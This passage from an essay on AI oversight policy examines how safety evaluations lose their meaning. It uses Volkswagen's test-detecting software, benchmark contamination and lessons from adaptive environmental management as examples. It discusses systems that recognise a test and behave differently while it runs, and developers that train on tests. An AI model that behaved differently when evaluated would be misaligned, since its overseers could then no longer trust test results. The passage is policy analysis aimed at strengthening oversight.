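A developer that knows the date of an evaluation can prepare for it, and one that knows the content can prepare without knowing the date. Gasser and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and altered the car's performance until the test ended. The US Environmental Protection Agency learned of this in 2015. Spot checks make it harder to prepare for a particular date, but Volkswagen's software would have worked on any day. Measuring the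 cars' emissions in ordinary traffic would have been a better check, and auditing an AI agent's ordinary sessions is better for the same reason.

Test scores can also lose their meaning when nobody intends to cheat. Gasser and colleagues recall that OpenAI disclosed in its report on GPT-4 that questions from several standard tests had accidentally got into the training data. After that, a better score could mean that the model was more capable or only that it had seen the questions. They list four warning signs:

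- Scores suddenly reach the top of the scale.
- The best systems all score about the same.
- Scores improve while results in real use do not.
- Test material turns up in the training data.

One proposal is to give every major evaluation framework a sunset clause, so that a test lapses unless someone has shown that it still measures the risk. The proposal also includes independent reviews of the tests, several measures instead of one combined score, and evaluators with different incentives. It would apply the same scrutiny to monitoring, because monitoring signals can lose their meaning too.

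A model's weights do not normally change during an evaluation, so the description of models as adapting while evaluators are testing them overstates the speed of the problem. Models adapt later, if the developer trains on the test or uses its scores to choose between versions, so keeping some tests away from the training teams should slow this down. Replacing tests also interrupts the record that makes a trend visible, but a developer can limit the disruption by running the old and new tests together for one or two rounds.

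Gasser and colleagues also criticise oversight built around a number fixed in advance, because it cannot adapt when the number turns out to be a poor measure. This criticism applies directly to the plausible range. It is strong if staff receive a bonus for keeping the count in range, since the bonus gives them a reason to find fewer unauthorised actions. It is weaker if a count outside the range only starts an inquiry, and if each scheduled evaluation includes a check on whether the signal is still worth measuring.

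A well-run programme can use a poor measure for years, as American duck hunting shows. Since 1995, federal managers have compared several population models with new data every year and used the results to set hunting rules. Johnson and Pine report in *Governing for Learning* that the managers eventually realised hunters wanted to take part and enjoy hunting, and that the programme's goal, the largest sustainable harvest, was a poor measure of this. Repeating the yearly calculation could not have revealed the problem, because every version of it assumed the same goal.

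### Why promised reviews do not happen

If the policy includes a date, a late evaluation is easy to notice, but a rushed one is harder to spot because it arrives on time with fewer tests, less time for each and old findings still open. When Anthropic missed its three-month deadline, it moved to a longer interval, partly to avoid rushing. Money can be as scarce as time. In METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI, the AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000, according to Charnock and colleagues.

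Srivastava proposes that permission to operate a system expire with the evidence supporting it, so a company that postpones an evaluation risks losing that permission. This also puts pressure on evaluators to finish, so the policy has to set the evaluation's minimum content in advance. If the evaluators cannot complete it, the company should restrict the system instead of accepting a shorter test.

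For decades, environmental agencies have promised to revisit their decisions, but the law gives them reasons not to. Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, explain that an American agency has to analyse a decision in great detail beforehand, take public comments and defend the result in court. Reopening the decision could mean repeating this process, so the agency has a strong reason to "never look back". It therefore tries to settle everything at once, including effects that nobody can yet predict.

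AI developers do not usually face that procedure, but they have a similar reason not to reopen a finished safety case. A new evaluation can reveal problems with a product that customers already rely on, whereas testing an unreleased model again at least helps the company decide whether to launch it.

Craig and Ruhl propose a separate legal track for decisions that suit adaptive management, and include a draft law. An agency would adopt a plan with goals, standards and monitoring, and could then adjust its measures without repeating the full procedure each time. It could intervene in an emergency, and would have to review the results at set pause points before starting the next round. The proposal combines a fixed schedule with the ability to respond between reviews.

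One objection is that the agency would have more freedom between pause points, when the public and the courts have less chance to challenge it. Nie and Schultz found that agencies already like vague commitments for this reason. Craig and Ruhl reply that their track would preserve public participation and judicial review in a different form, and they do not want it used for most agency decisions. Under an equivalent arrangement, an AI developer could adjust safeguards between evaluations but could not skip the evaluations or choose their dates.

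Johnson and Pine put more weight on incentives than on legal procedure. They argue that adaptive programmes fail predictably because institutions reward stability and punish managers who admit that an earlier decision was wrong. The typical failed programme, which they call "adaptive in name only", has no written list of competing explanations, too little money for monitoring, and no rule for what to change if the results are surprising. Years later it has plenty of data, but nobody has learned anything from them.

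They recommend simple procedures, clear authority, permanent funding for monitoring, public access to the data and reasoning, and performance reviews that reward people for changing course when the evidence calls for it. The funding advice fits CCSBT's trouble with gene-tagging. Rewarding revision is harder to get right because managers could make changes just to look responsive, the kind of tinkering Basson and Polacheck wanted to prevent. A company could instead reward staff for reporting a failed assumption early, whether or not the report leads to a change.

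Johnson and Pine argue from experience and earlier literature rather than new data, and their examples show how hard the reforms are. On the Missouri River, independent scientific review built enough trust for recommendations to move forward, but some participants worked outside the process to limit what it could do. The duck programme has still not combined its hunting and habitat decisions, although a national plan called for this in 2012.

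They also advise managers to check, before starting an adaptive programme, whether they will be able to change the decision later. A developer that offers a model through its own servers can restrict or withdraw it after an alarm. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and after an alarm the developer can do little more than warn users and use the finding in the next release. Most of the safety evaluation therefore has to come before the decision to publish the weights.
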